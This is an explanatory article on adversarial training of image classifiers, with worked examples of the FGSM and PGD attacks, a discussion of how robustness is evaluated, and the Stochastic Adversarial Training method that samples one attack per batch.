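# Stochastic adversarial training: using random perturbations to make neural networks robust to adversarial inputs

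## Adversarial training and the points where chance enters it

Adversarial training is a way to train a neural network so that small, deliberate changes to its input do not change its answers. At every step, the trainer attacks the current network and then trains it on the altered inputs. Stochastic adversarial training makes part of this process random: which attack the trainer uses, where the attack starts, what noise goes into the image, or how the network computes. Madaan, Shin and Hwang gave the name to one such method, which draws one attack at random for each batch of images, though adversarial training already involved chance before then.

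Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and much of it uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, with 10,000 test images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, includes for comparison one conventionally trained network, which classifies 94.78% of the test images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 0.0% when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

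### Adversarial examples, threat models and norms

A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1: 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each. An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a network gets it wrong. Something has to limit "slightly", or the attacker could simply replace the cat with a picture of a truck. That limit is the threat model, the set of changes the attacker may make. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe the usual choice: every valid image $z$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original $x$,

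$$\{\, z \in [0,1]^d : \|z - x\|_p \le \epsilon \,\}.$$

The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the maximum size of the perturbation, measured in a chosen norm. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single value, the l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. For example, a change of (0.03, −0.04, 0) to three values has l-infinity size 0.04, l2 size 0.05 and l1 size 0.07. An l-infinity budget lets the attacker change every value by up to $\epsilon$, whereas attacks under an l1 budget tend to make large changes to a few values. The standard CIFAR-10 setting is an l-infinity budget of 8/255, about 0.031.

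Robustness in one norm only partly carries over to another. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) lists a large network that was trained against l-infinity changes and withstands l2 changes of size 0.5 on 69.78% of test images. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues) lists 84.86% for the same architecture trained against l2 changes with the same amount of synthetic data. This 15-point gap is one reason to train on more than one kind of attack.

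### A minimisation over a maximum

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses. Written as an average over a training set, it is:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x_i$ for one of the $n$ training images, $y_i$ for its correct label, $\delta_i$ for the change to that image, $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed changes, and $L$ for the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker looks for the allowed change that makes the loss largest (the inner maximum), and the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss small even under that change (the outer minimum). If the loss were small for every allowed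 change to an image, no attack within the threat model could succeed on that image.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the trainer approximates it by running an attack on each batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights by gradient descent on the loss at the attacked images. Changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, so it is not obvious that this update reduces the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that for smooth functions the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a valid direction of descent. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, works through the linear case, where the theorem needs a unique worst perturbation and weights that are not all zero. Deep networks violate the theorem's assumptions because their functions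 have kinks and the attack only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this but reported that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

### FGSM and PGD, worked in numbers

The two standard attacks are easiest to follow on a classifier with three inputs. Let the image be $x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.2)$, the weights $w = (3, -2, 1)$ and the bias $-0.5$. The score is $1.5 - 0.8 + 0.2 - 0.5 = 0.4$. A positive score means "cat", and the image shows a cat. Logistic regression turns a score $s$ into a probability of "cat", $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which is 0.60 here, and the loss is $-\log 0.60 = 0.51$.

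The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Here it is $-(1-0.60)\,w = (-1.20,\ 0.80,\ -0.40)$.
2. Keep only the signs: $(-1, +1, -1)$.
3. Multiply by the budget, say $\epsilon = 0.1$, and add the result to the image, which gives $(0.4, 0.5, 0.1)$.

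The new score is $1.2 - 1.0 + 0.1 - 0.5 = -0.2$, so the classifier no longer outputs "cat", and the loss has risen to 0.80. The score fell by 0.6, which is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. No other change within the same l-infinity budget lowers the score more, because FGSM gives the exact worst case for logistic regression, as *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) notes. An l2 or l1 budget of 0.1 would not be enough to change this image's classification. The largest possible drop is the budget times the Euclidean length of the weights under l2, about 0.37, and the budget times the largest absolute weight under l1, 0.3.

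The trainer then takes one gradient step on the attacked image with a learning rate of 1, which moves the weights to about $(3.22, -1.73, 1.05)$ and the bias to 0.05. The worst-case score for this image rises from −0.2 to 0.58, so the attack now fails. A real training set has tens of thousands of images, and a correction for one can undo the correction for another.

Random perturbations do much less damage than perturbations chosen to cause errors. If each of the three inputs moves by an independent, uniformly random amount between −0.1 and 0.1, the original classifier errs in one of 36 draws on average. The gap widens with the number of inputs. For a linear classifier on 3,072 values with weights of equal magnitude, the worst-case drop in the score is 96 times the standard deviation of the drop that uniform noise produces. Probabilistic robustness, the chance that a prediction stays correct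 when the perturbation comes from a stated distribution, is therefore a much weaker requirement than robustness to every allowed change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that deep networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable for the same reason. One network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

FGSM is exact only where the loss is close to linear. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient each time, and returns to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it:

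$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The symbol $\Pi$ stands for that return. For an l-infinity budget it just clips each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original. In the version that Mądry and colleagues trained with, $x^0$ is a uniformly random point in the allowed set instead of the image itself. On the three-input classifier, with a step size of $\alpha = 0.04$ and one arbitrary random start, the attack runs like this:

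| Step | Change to the three inputs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | (0.05, −0.02, 0.08) | 0.67 |
| 1 | (0.01, 0.02, 0.04) | 0.43 |
| 2 | (−0.03, 0.06, 0.00) | 0.19 |
| 3 | (−0.07, 0.10, −0.04) | −0.05 |
| 4 | (−0.10, 0.10, −0.08) | −0.18 |
| 5 | (−0.10, 0.10, −0.10) | −0.20 |

Clipping begins at step 4, and step 5 reaches the corner that FGSM finds. On a linear classifier, every starting point leads to that corner if the attacker takes enough steps. In a deep network, the gradient varies with the input, so different starting points can lead to different adversarial examples.

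The extra steps matter for training. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples at large budgets overfitted to that narrow set of examples and had no robustness to PGD. Later researchers call a sudden loss of robustness of this kind catastrophic overfitting.

### How much the random start matters

A single random start would approximate the inner maximum poorly if some starting points led to far higher loss than others. Mądry and colleagues tested for this using five images from CIFAR-10 and five from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, they ran PGD on each image from 100,000 uniformly random starts, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising.

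The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers. The end points were far apart, at about the distance expected between two random points in the allowed set, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. So there are many different adversarial examples around one image, and they raise the network's loss by about the same amount.

This suggested that one random start per training example is enough, because any start leads to a near-worst example and each image gets a fresh start on every pass over the data. Mądry and colleagues concluded that several restarts within one batch would bring no benefit. The weights change between passes, so these fresh starts are not equivalent to repeated restarts against the same network. They do add variety, which *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence (2018)* credits to the random start, in contrast to the deterministic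 FGSM.

The random start can also affect the final perturbation regardless of the shape of the loss, because the attack may take too few steps to cross the allowed range. The CIFAR-10 recipe in the 2017 paper used 7 steps of 2 brightness levels each, 14 levels in total, in a range 16 levels wide. Even if the gradient never changed sign, one pixel value in eight would start too far from the boundary it was moving toward to reach it. More recent recipes take 10 steps of the same size, which is enough to cross the whole range.

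Restarts do matter in testing. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had 93.2% accuracy against 40-step PGD with one start per image and 90.4% with 20 starts. With 100 steps, the figures were 91.8% and 89.3%. The 2.8-point drop at 40 steps is as large as many of the improvements that new training methods offer. These results are compatible with the tight clustering of losses across starts, because an attacker who restarts needs only one success per image. An image close to the decision boundary can be misclassified from a slightly better start even though the losses barely differ. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) also reports that most attacks gain from random restarts, especially against models trained for robustness.

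### The points where chance can enter

The random start is the oldest and most common use of chance inside the attack, but a designer can randomise other parts of the loop:

- The starting point: the attack begins somewhere random in the allowed set.
- Added noise: the trainer adds uniform or Gaussian noise to the image, before a gradient step or in place of one.
- The choice of attack: the trainer draws one attack from a list, for instance one for each norm, instead of running them all.
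- A sampled perturbation: the trainer draws the change from a distribution over harmful changes, where PGD would compute a single one.
- The input transformation: the image passes through a random crop, resizing or similar operation on its way to the network.
- The network's own computation: random noise enters the weights or the values passing between layers.

Ordinary training is random too. The initial weights and the order of the images differ from run to run, and Mądry and colleagues also cropped and flipped their CIFAR-10 images at random. The effect of any added randomness therefore has to be distinguishable from the variation these sources already cause.

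### Chance in training and chance at test time

Random starts and random choices of attack are used only during training. The trained network always gives the same answer for the same image, so an evaluator can attack it like any other network. Noise inside the network and random input transformations often stay on when the network is in use. Some designs, such as smoothed classifiers, need this because they average predictions over Gaussian noise to obtain a certified radius, a distance within which, with a stated confidence, the prediction will not change.

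Randomness at test time makes the network harder to evaluate, whether or not it makes it more robust. Each time the attacker asks for a gradient, the answer is different, and an attack that follows single draws wanders. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call these stochastic gradients. They assume an attacker who knows the architecture, the weights and the distribution of the randomness, but not the particular draw that the network will make. That attacker should go after the average behaviour. For a classifier $f$ that first applies a random transformation $t$ from a distribution $T$, expectation over transformation (EOT) uses the identity

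$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

The attacker draws $n$ transformations, computes the gradient for each, and steps along the average. The same method works for random weights or activations, as *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) describes. If the true gradient for one pixel is 0.2 and the randomness adds normal noise with standard deviation 1, a single draw has the right sign 58% of the time, and the average of 100 draws has it 98% of the time. Averaging 100 draws takes 100 times as many gradients, so a 20-step attack needs 2,000 per image. An evaluator without enough compute for this will overestimate the robustness of a random network.

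Defences that deny attackers useful gradients have often been broken. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on this effect, through randomness or by other means. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was not among the seven, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. More recently, Huang and colleagues tested a 2025 classifier that relies on random noise at test time, and its robust accuracy dropped substantially under expectation over transformation (EOT). They also explain that RobustBench does not accept defences with randomness at test time because adaptive attacks frequently break them and a fair evaluation takes more care and money.

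A random classifier can also look worse than it is. If it classifies an unmodified image correctly 95% of the time, it will be right 20 times in a row with probability 0.36. An evaluator who tries 20 attacks and counts any error as a successful attack would therefore record a success 64% of the time even if the attacks had no effect. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) points out this problem and reports the probability of a correct prediction instead.

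### How researchers measure a gain

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget, so it depends on which attack is used. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio (2025)* reports that one training method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 reaches 51.31% robust accuracy against 50-step PGD but only 42.43% against AutoAttack. Comparing the first figure with another method's AutoAttack score would overstate the first method's advantage by about nine points.

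When a model is tested against several attacks, union accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly under all of them. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) computes a measure of this kind by taking the worst result for each image across several attacks. Union accuracy can be well below the accuracy under any single attack. If a model classifies 60% of images correctly under an l-infinity attack and 60% under an l2 attack, it may classify anywhere from 20% to 60% correctly under both, although the average over the two attacks is always 60%.

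AutoAttack is the closest thing the field has to a standard test of robustness. Croce and Hein built it because PGD can fail even when a network is not robust. PGD's fixed step size may suit one network and not another, and its usual loss, cross-entropy, breaks down when a network's outputs are very large. Multiplying every output by 1,000 changes no decision, but it can round the gradient to zero, so that PGD makes no progress. AutoAttack combines four attacks and has no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the outputs. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and queries the network up to 5,000 times. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and found lower robust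 accuracy than the original papers had reported in all cases but one, often by more than 10 percentage points.

AutoAttack is meant as a minimum test, and a fixed suite can miss what an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence, finds. RobustBench lists a network's accuracy under AutoAttack separately from the lowest accuracy found by any known attack. An add-on called MeanSparse raises the top-ranked network's accuracy to 75.28% under AutoAttack. An adaptive attack that used a smooth approximation of the add-on's layer to compute gradients cut this to 73.10%, below the accuracy of the network without the add-on. Accuracy also fell from 71.28% to 64.20% for a defence based on differential equations, and from 18.50% to 7.40% for one with an unusual activation function.

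### What a convincing test reports

Judging a robustness result starts with the budget and norm, then the attack and its number of steps and restarts, and, for a network that is random at test time, the number of EOT samples. Athalye and colleagues list five results that are warning signs of obfuscated gradients: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, attacks without gradients beat attacks with them, an unlimited budget fails to bring accuracy to zero, random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, or a larger budget does not make the attack more successful. Many later papers treated the absence of these signs as proof of robustness. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) shows that a defence that injects noise can pass the whole checklist and still score well because of bad gradients, so an adaptive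 attack provides better evidence than the checklist.

Several training runs with different random seeds are also necessary. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast training method that was the strongest of its kind when it worked but collapsed in half of its runs. A single successful run would not have revealed this problem. With a safeguard added, all four runs succeeded, with an accuracy of 50.45% under AutoAttack and a standard deviation of 0.20 points. That accuracy is 0.46 points above the best earlier fast method. The spread is similar or smaller for slower, stable training, where Huang and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.20 points at 8/255. The test set also adds sampling error, which at 50% accuracy is about half a point on 10,000 images and 1.6 points on 1,000, though two methods tested on the same images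 share some of it.

Gains from extra compute can be mistaken for gains from the method itself. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training iteration with a 10-step attack takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Longer training also helps by itself. Wu and colleagues raised one network from 71.31% to 72.52% by training for three times as many epochs and changing nothing else. A random method that takes more or less time per step should therefore be compared with a baseline given the same total training time.

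The most informative experiment for a stochastic method is an ablation that removes only the randomness. Such ablations are rarer than they should be, because the natural baseline usually differs in other ways too. Comparing PGD with a random start to plain FGSM, for example, cannot isolate the effect of chance, because the two also differ in the number of steps. A clean ablation would start PGD from the image itself and keep the number of steps the same. It would replace a random choice among three attacks with a fixed cycle that uses each equally often, and replace freshly drawn noise with one pattern of the same size for each image, kept throughout training. If the gain remains, it came from the extra attacks or the larger perturbations rather than the randomness.

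### The best CIFAR-10 results in 2026

The record for robust accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 is about 75%. The first entry on RobustBench is a network by Bartoldson and colleagues with 73.71%. Wu and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, report 74.97% for a vision transformer that is not on the leaderboard. (One table in their paper gives 74.94%.)

| Network | Synthetic training images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
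|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional training, no defence | none | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Huang and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | none | 89.18% | 57.71% |
| Huang and colleagues, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 95.13% | 72.03% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues, ViT-L/2 | 50 million | 95.76% | 74.97% |

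All of the robust networks in the table were trained with PGD and use no randomness at test time. Much of the improvement in robust accuracy came from synthetic images, larger networks and longer training. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train and beat the previous leader by 2.6 points. A new method tested on a small network without extra data should therefore be compared with similar networks, which typically score 50% to 58%. At that level, a verified gain of two or three points under AutoAttack is substantial, but the same gain measured only under PGD could disappear under a stronger attack.

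Robust networks are also less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 4.8 to 7.8 points lower than that of conventional networks with the same architecture.

Robust accuracy probably cannot reach 100% on this benchmark. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to their training runs and predicted that it levels off near 90%, however much compute is used. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. The researchers judged 727 of these invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or had produced a convincing picture of something else. If people can classify all of the remaining images correctly, average human accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. Excluding the invalid images raises the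 network's own score from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three colleagues are a small and not very independent panel, but some of the network's shortfall from 100% is plainly due to invalid images in the benchmark.

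## Stochastic Adversarial Training: one randomly chosen attack per batch

The CIFAR-10 records above are all for l-infinity attacks, and a network trained on those attacks can still be easy to fool with other kinds of attack. In *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021) trained a network on l-infinity attacks. It classified 44.9% of the test images correctly under such attacks but only 26.2% under l1 attacks. Its union accuracy over l-infinity, l1 and l2 attacks was 25.6%. A network trained on l2 attacks was only slightly better, at 28.6%.

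One remedy is to train on all three kinds of attack for every batch of images, but this takes about three times as long as training on one. Stochastic Adversarial Training (SAT), which Madaan and colleagues introduced in the same paper, instead picks one of the three at random for each batch. SAT takes about as long as ordinary adversarial training and gives roughly the same robustness as averaging the loss over all three attacks. Methods that train on the worst attack for each image usually reach a higher union accuracy, and a short calculation shows why.

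### Why robustness in one norm does not carry over

Madaan and colleagues used CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 for l-infinity, 128/255 (about 0.5) for l2 and 2000/255 (about 7.8) for l1. Each budget allows some changes that the other two forbid. Under the l-infinity budget, an attacker can change all 3,072 colour values by 8 brightness levels each. Under the l2 budget, the attacker can change one value by 128 levels or all of them by a little over 2. Under the l1 budget, the attacker can change seven values from 0 to 255.

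Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some problems no classifier can resist attacks in two norms at once. Their example has two classes, +1 and −1, with one strong feature that usually equals the class label and many weak features. Each weak feature is normally distributed with a mean slightly above zero in class +1 and slightly below zero in class −1. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features with means of ±0.02 and a standard deviation of 1. In class +1 their sum averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of the sum gives the right class 97.7% of the time.

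An l-infinity change of 0.04 per feature moves the average sum from 200 to −200 but barely alters the strong feature. An l1 change of 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1 but can move the sum by only 2. Combining the two kinds of feature does not help. If an l1 attacker flips the strong feature in class +1, the result has the same distribution as class −1 after an l-infinity attacker has raised its weak features, so any answer the classifier gives is wrong for one of the two. Averaged over both attacks, every classifier errs at least half the time, so none does better than giving the same answer for every input.

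On photographs the conflict is milder. Tramèr and Boneh trained separate CIFAR-10 networks that reached 71.0% accuracy under l-infinity attacks with a budget of 4/255 and 66.2% under l1 attacks. Without any conflict, a single network could have reached a union accuracy of 66.2%, but their best reached 61.1%. The conflict can also be lopsided. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes fine-tuning an l-infinity-robust network on different attacks in turn. Training on norm-bounded attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, which change meaningful properties of an image such as its hue, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to norm-bounded ones.

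### Average loss, maximum loss and multi steepest descent

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to train on several attacks. Both run every attack on every image. If there are $n$ attacks and $\delta_k$ is the change that attack $k$ finds, the two losses for an image $x$ with label $y$ are

$$L_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} L(\theta,\, x+\delta_k,\, y), \qquad L_{\max} = \max_{k}\, L(\theta,\, x+\delta_k,\, y).$$

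Average-loss training prepares the network for an attacker who picks a norm at random, while maximum-loss training prepares it for one who picks the most damaging norm for each image. Union accuracy measures robustness to the second kind of attacker. The computation either method requires grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, argued that running the attacks separately misses perturbations that a combined attack would find. Their alternative, multi steepest descent, is a single version of PGD that considers all three norms at every step:

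1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation.
2. Take one step for each norm, and bring each result back within that norm's budget.
3. Compute the loss at all three candidates and keep the one with the highest loss.
4. Repeat from there.

The steps differ because each norm measures distance differently. The gradient for the three-input classifier in the previous section was (−1.20, 0.80, −0.40). An l-infinity step changes all three inputs by the same amount, in the direction (−1, 1, −1). An l2 step follows the gradient, in the direction (−0.80, 0.53, −0.27). A pure l1 step changes only the first input, in the direction (−1, 0, 0). Changing one value at a time is very slow on an image with thousands of values, so practical l1 attacks spread each step over the values with the largest gradients.

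On CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues reported a union accuracy of 47.0% for multi steepest descent, 40.6% for average-loss training and 34.9% for maximum-loss training. They used a PreAct ResNet-18, a fairly small network, with perturbation budgets of 0.03 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1, and tested on 1,000 images with ten restarts for nearly all attacks. On MNIST, multi steepest descent also had the highest union accuracy (58.4%), but maximum-loss training (42.1%) beat average-loss training (34.9%).

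This reversal suggests that the two simpler methods are sensitive to their settings. In the MNIST search of Maini and colleagues, only 10% of the configurations for maximum-loss training exceeded 40% robust accuracy, while about 40% of those for multi steepest descent exceeded 50%. The advantage of multi steepest descent on CIFAR-10 may therefore come partly from easier tuning. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) later trained the same kind of network with both methods and found no real difference in union accuracy, with 44.0% for maximum-loss training and 43.9% for multi steepest descent.

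Training on several norms can also fail without the training loss showing it. On MNIST, the multi-norm networks of Tramèr and Boneh learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, so this blocks small l-infinity changes. An l1 or l2 attacker can push a few pixels over the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so it cannot guide PGD to these changes. Gradient-free attacks found them and cut accuracy to about 50%. Whether training averages over attacks, takes their maximum or samples from them, it depends on attacks strong enough to find the harmful changes.

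### How SAT works and what it costs

Madaan and colleagues conjectured that training has to cover all the attacks over time but does not need to use them all on every image. For each batch, SAT does the following:

1. Choose one attack from the set, each with probability $1/n$.
2. Run that attack on every image in the batch, against the current weights.
3. Update the weights on the attacked images.

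The attack set contained PGD with 10 steps for l-infinity, 10 steps for l2 and 20 steps for l1. Average-loss training runs all 40 steps for each batch, while SAT runs 13.3 on average.

The measured training times match this closely. On CIFAR-10, training on a single norm took 4.5 hours for l-infinity, 3.7 for l2 and 8.1 for l1. These add up to 16.3 hours, almost exactly what average-loss and maximum-loss training took, and their mean is 5.4 hours, against 5.5 for SAT. (The paper's text puts the speed-up at a factor of four, but its tables show about three.)

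Adding an attack to SAT lengthens training only if that attack is slower than the average of the others. Madaan and colleagues added a spatial attack, which rotates and shifts the image, to the set of attacks in their full method. CIFAR-10 training then took 6.0 hours instead of 8.4, presumably because the new attack is fast. Accuracy under spatial attack rose from 52.4% to 68.9%.

### Why SAT does not target the worst case

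Average-loss training and SAT both treat the perturbation $\delta_k$ as fixed once the attack has found it, and compute the gradient only with respect to the weights. SAT draws attack $k$ with probability $1/n$, so its expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{k}\big[\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta_k, y)\big] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta_k, y) = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{avg}}.$$

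This is the gradient that average-loss training uses, so from the same weights, SAT takes the same step on average, with some noise from the random choice of attack. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (Xiao, Qin and colleagues, 2022) treats SAT and average-loss training as different algorithms for the same objective. It places maximum-loss training and multi steepest descent under a different objective, the worst case.

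The equality holds for one update at a time. Complete training runs will still differ, because each SAT update changes the weights before the next attack, and because SAT trains on only a third as many attacked images per pass over the data.

Suppose the three attacks on an image give losses of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.5. The average loss is 1.0 and the maximum is 2.0. SAT works with a loss of 2.0 one time in three and 0.5 the rest of the time. Its expected loss is also 1.0, with a variance of

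$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2.0-1.0)^2+\tfrac{2}{3}(0.5-1.0)^2 = 0.5,$$

or a standard deviation of 0.71. Now suppose that different weights would give losses of 1.4, 1.0 and 1.0. The maximum has fallen from 2.0 to 1.4, so maximum-loss training would prefer these weights. The average has risen from 1.0 to 1.13, so average-loss training would reject them, and so, in expectation, would SAT. The hardest attack gets a third of the weight however far behind the network is on it.

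Choosing an attack separately for each image adds less noise than choosing one for the whole batch. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) describes SAT as choosing an attack for each input, but Madaan and colleagues choose one per batch. If all 128 images in a batch had the losses above, the batch's mean loss would have a variance of 0.5 with a single draw and 0.004 with a separate draw for each image.

Over a full run, the three attacks are drawn almost equally often. With 50,000 training images, batches of 128 and 30 passes over the data, each attack is used on about 3,900 of the roughly 11,700 batches, give or take 50. Madaan and colleagues suggest that the randomness itself improves generalisation and convergence by preventing overfitting to one type of attack. But their ablation has no run that rotates through the attacks in a fixed order, so it provides no evidence that the random order matters.

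### SAT against the costlier methods

Madaan and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, with the same budgets for both. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 for 30 passes over the data and ran each method three times. Their l-infinity and l2 tests included PGD, AutoAttack and the Brendel–Bethge attack, which searches along the boundary between classes. The l2 tests also included the Carlini–Wagner attack. For l1 they used SLIDE (Tramèr and Boneh's l1 version of PGD), an optimisation attack called EAD, and salt-and-pepper noise. The union and average columns below cover all three norms.

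| Training method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 union | CIFAR-10 average | Hours | SVHN union | SVHN average | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity attacks only | 86.8% | 25.6% | 41.9% | 4.5 | 8.1% | 28.3% | 6.2 |
| SAT | 86.6% | 35.0% | 54.6% | 5.5 | 26.2% | 51.0% | 7.6 |
| Average loss | 86.0% | 34.1% | 53.7% | 16.9 | 20.4% | 45.9% | 24.1 |
| Maximum loss | 84.2% | 39.7% | 54.1% | 16.3 | 28.8% | 44.7% | 22.7 |
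| Multi steepest descent | 82.7% | 42.7% | 53.6% | 16.7 | 34.1% | 44.0% | 23.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the results of SAT and average-loss training are within a point of each other, as the derivation predicts. Later comparisons found similar results. Xiao and colleagues measured a union accuracy of 43.12% for SAT and 43.28% for average-loss training, with standard deviations over five runs of 1.89 and 0.55 points, respectively. SAT's similar mean and wider spread are what one would expect from a noisier estimate of the same gradient.

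On SVHN, SAT is 5.8 points ahead of average-loss training. The derivation does not explain this gap, but poor tuning of the average-loss baseline might. Madaan and colleagues found that maximum-loss training and multi steepest descent were sensitive to the learning rate on SVHN, and they lowered the peak rate from 0.21 to 0.01 for those two methods. They mention no such adjustment for average-loss training, whose union accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across runs, the largest of any method.

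The methods that target the worst case have the higher union accuracy on both datasets. *S2O* (2026), which uses the same measure for its own multi-norm results, notes that union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest accuracy in any single norm. On CIFAR-10, every method in the table that trains on several attacks has its lowest accuracy under l-infinity. SAT classified 35.1% of images correctly under l-infinity attacks, 61.8% under l1 and 66.9% under l2, and nearly every image that survived the l-infinity attacks also survived the others. Multi steepest descent had 43.5%, 54.3% and 63.1%. Its accuracy was lower than SAT's under l1 and l2 but 8.4 points higher under l-infinity, the norm that limits union accuracy. SAT used two batches in three to train on l1 and l2 attacks, which the network already handled better.

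The order reverses for average accuracy, which is 54.6% for SAT and 53.6% for multi steepest descent. This measure would matter if attackers picked a norm at random, but an attacker who can choose will use whichever norm works. Madaan and colleagues conclude that SAT reduces training time by about 68% relative to the other multi-attack methods but does not improve robustness.

All methods in the table were trained for 30 passes over the data, but SAT could make about 90 passes in the time that average-loss training takes. The table doesn't show whether this extra training would narrow SAT's gap to multi steepest descent.

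### MNG-AC: consistent predictions and learned noise

SAT is one of three parts of Madaan and colleagues' method, Meta Noise Generator with Adversarial Consistency (MNG-AC). The other two are a penalty for inconsistent predictions and a small second network that generates noise.

For every image, MNG-AC uses the original, an attacked version from SAT and a noisy version. The noise generator is a four-layer convolutional network that takes the image and Gaussian random numbers and outputs a change to the image. The trainer then shrinks that change to fit the norm and budget of the attack that SAT drew for the batch.

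The classifier assigns class probabilities $p^{\text{clean}}$, $p^{\text{adv}}$ and $p^{\text{aug}}$ to the original, attacked and noisy versions. If $M$ is the mean of the three, the consistency loss is

$$L_{\text{ac}} = \frac{1}{3}\Big(D_{\text{KL}}(p^{\text{clean}}\,\|\,M) + D_{\text{KL}}(p^{\text{adv}}\,\|\,M) + D_{\text{KL}}(p^{\text{aug}}\,\|\,M)\Big),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The loss is zero when the three predictions agree, even if they are all wrong. The trainer therefore adds it to the usual classification loss on the attacked image:

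$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{cls}}(x^{\text{adv}}) + \beta\, L_{\text{ac}}, \qquad \beta = 12.$$

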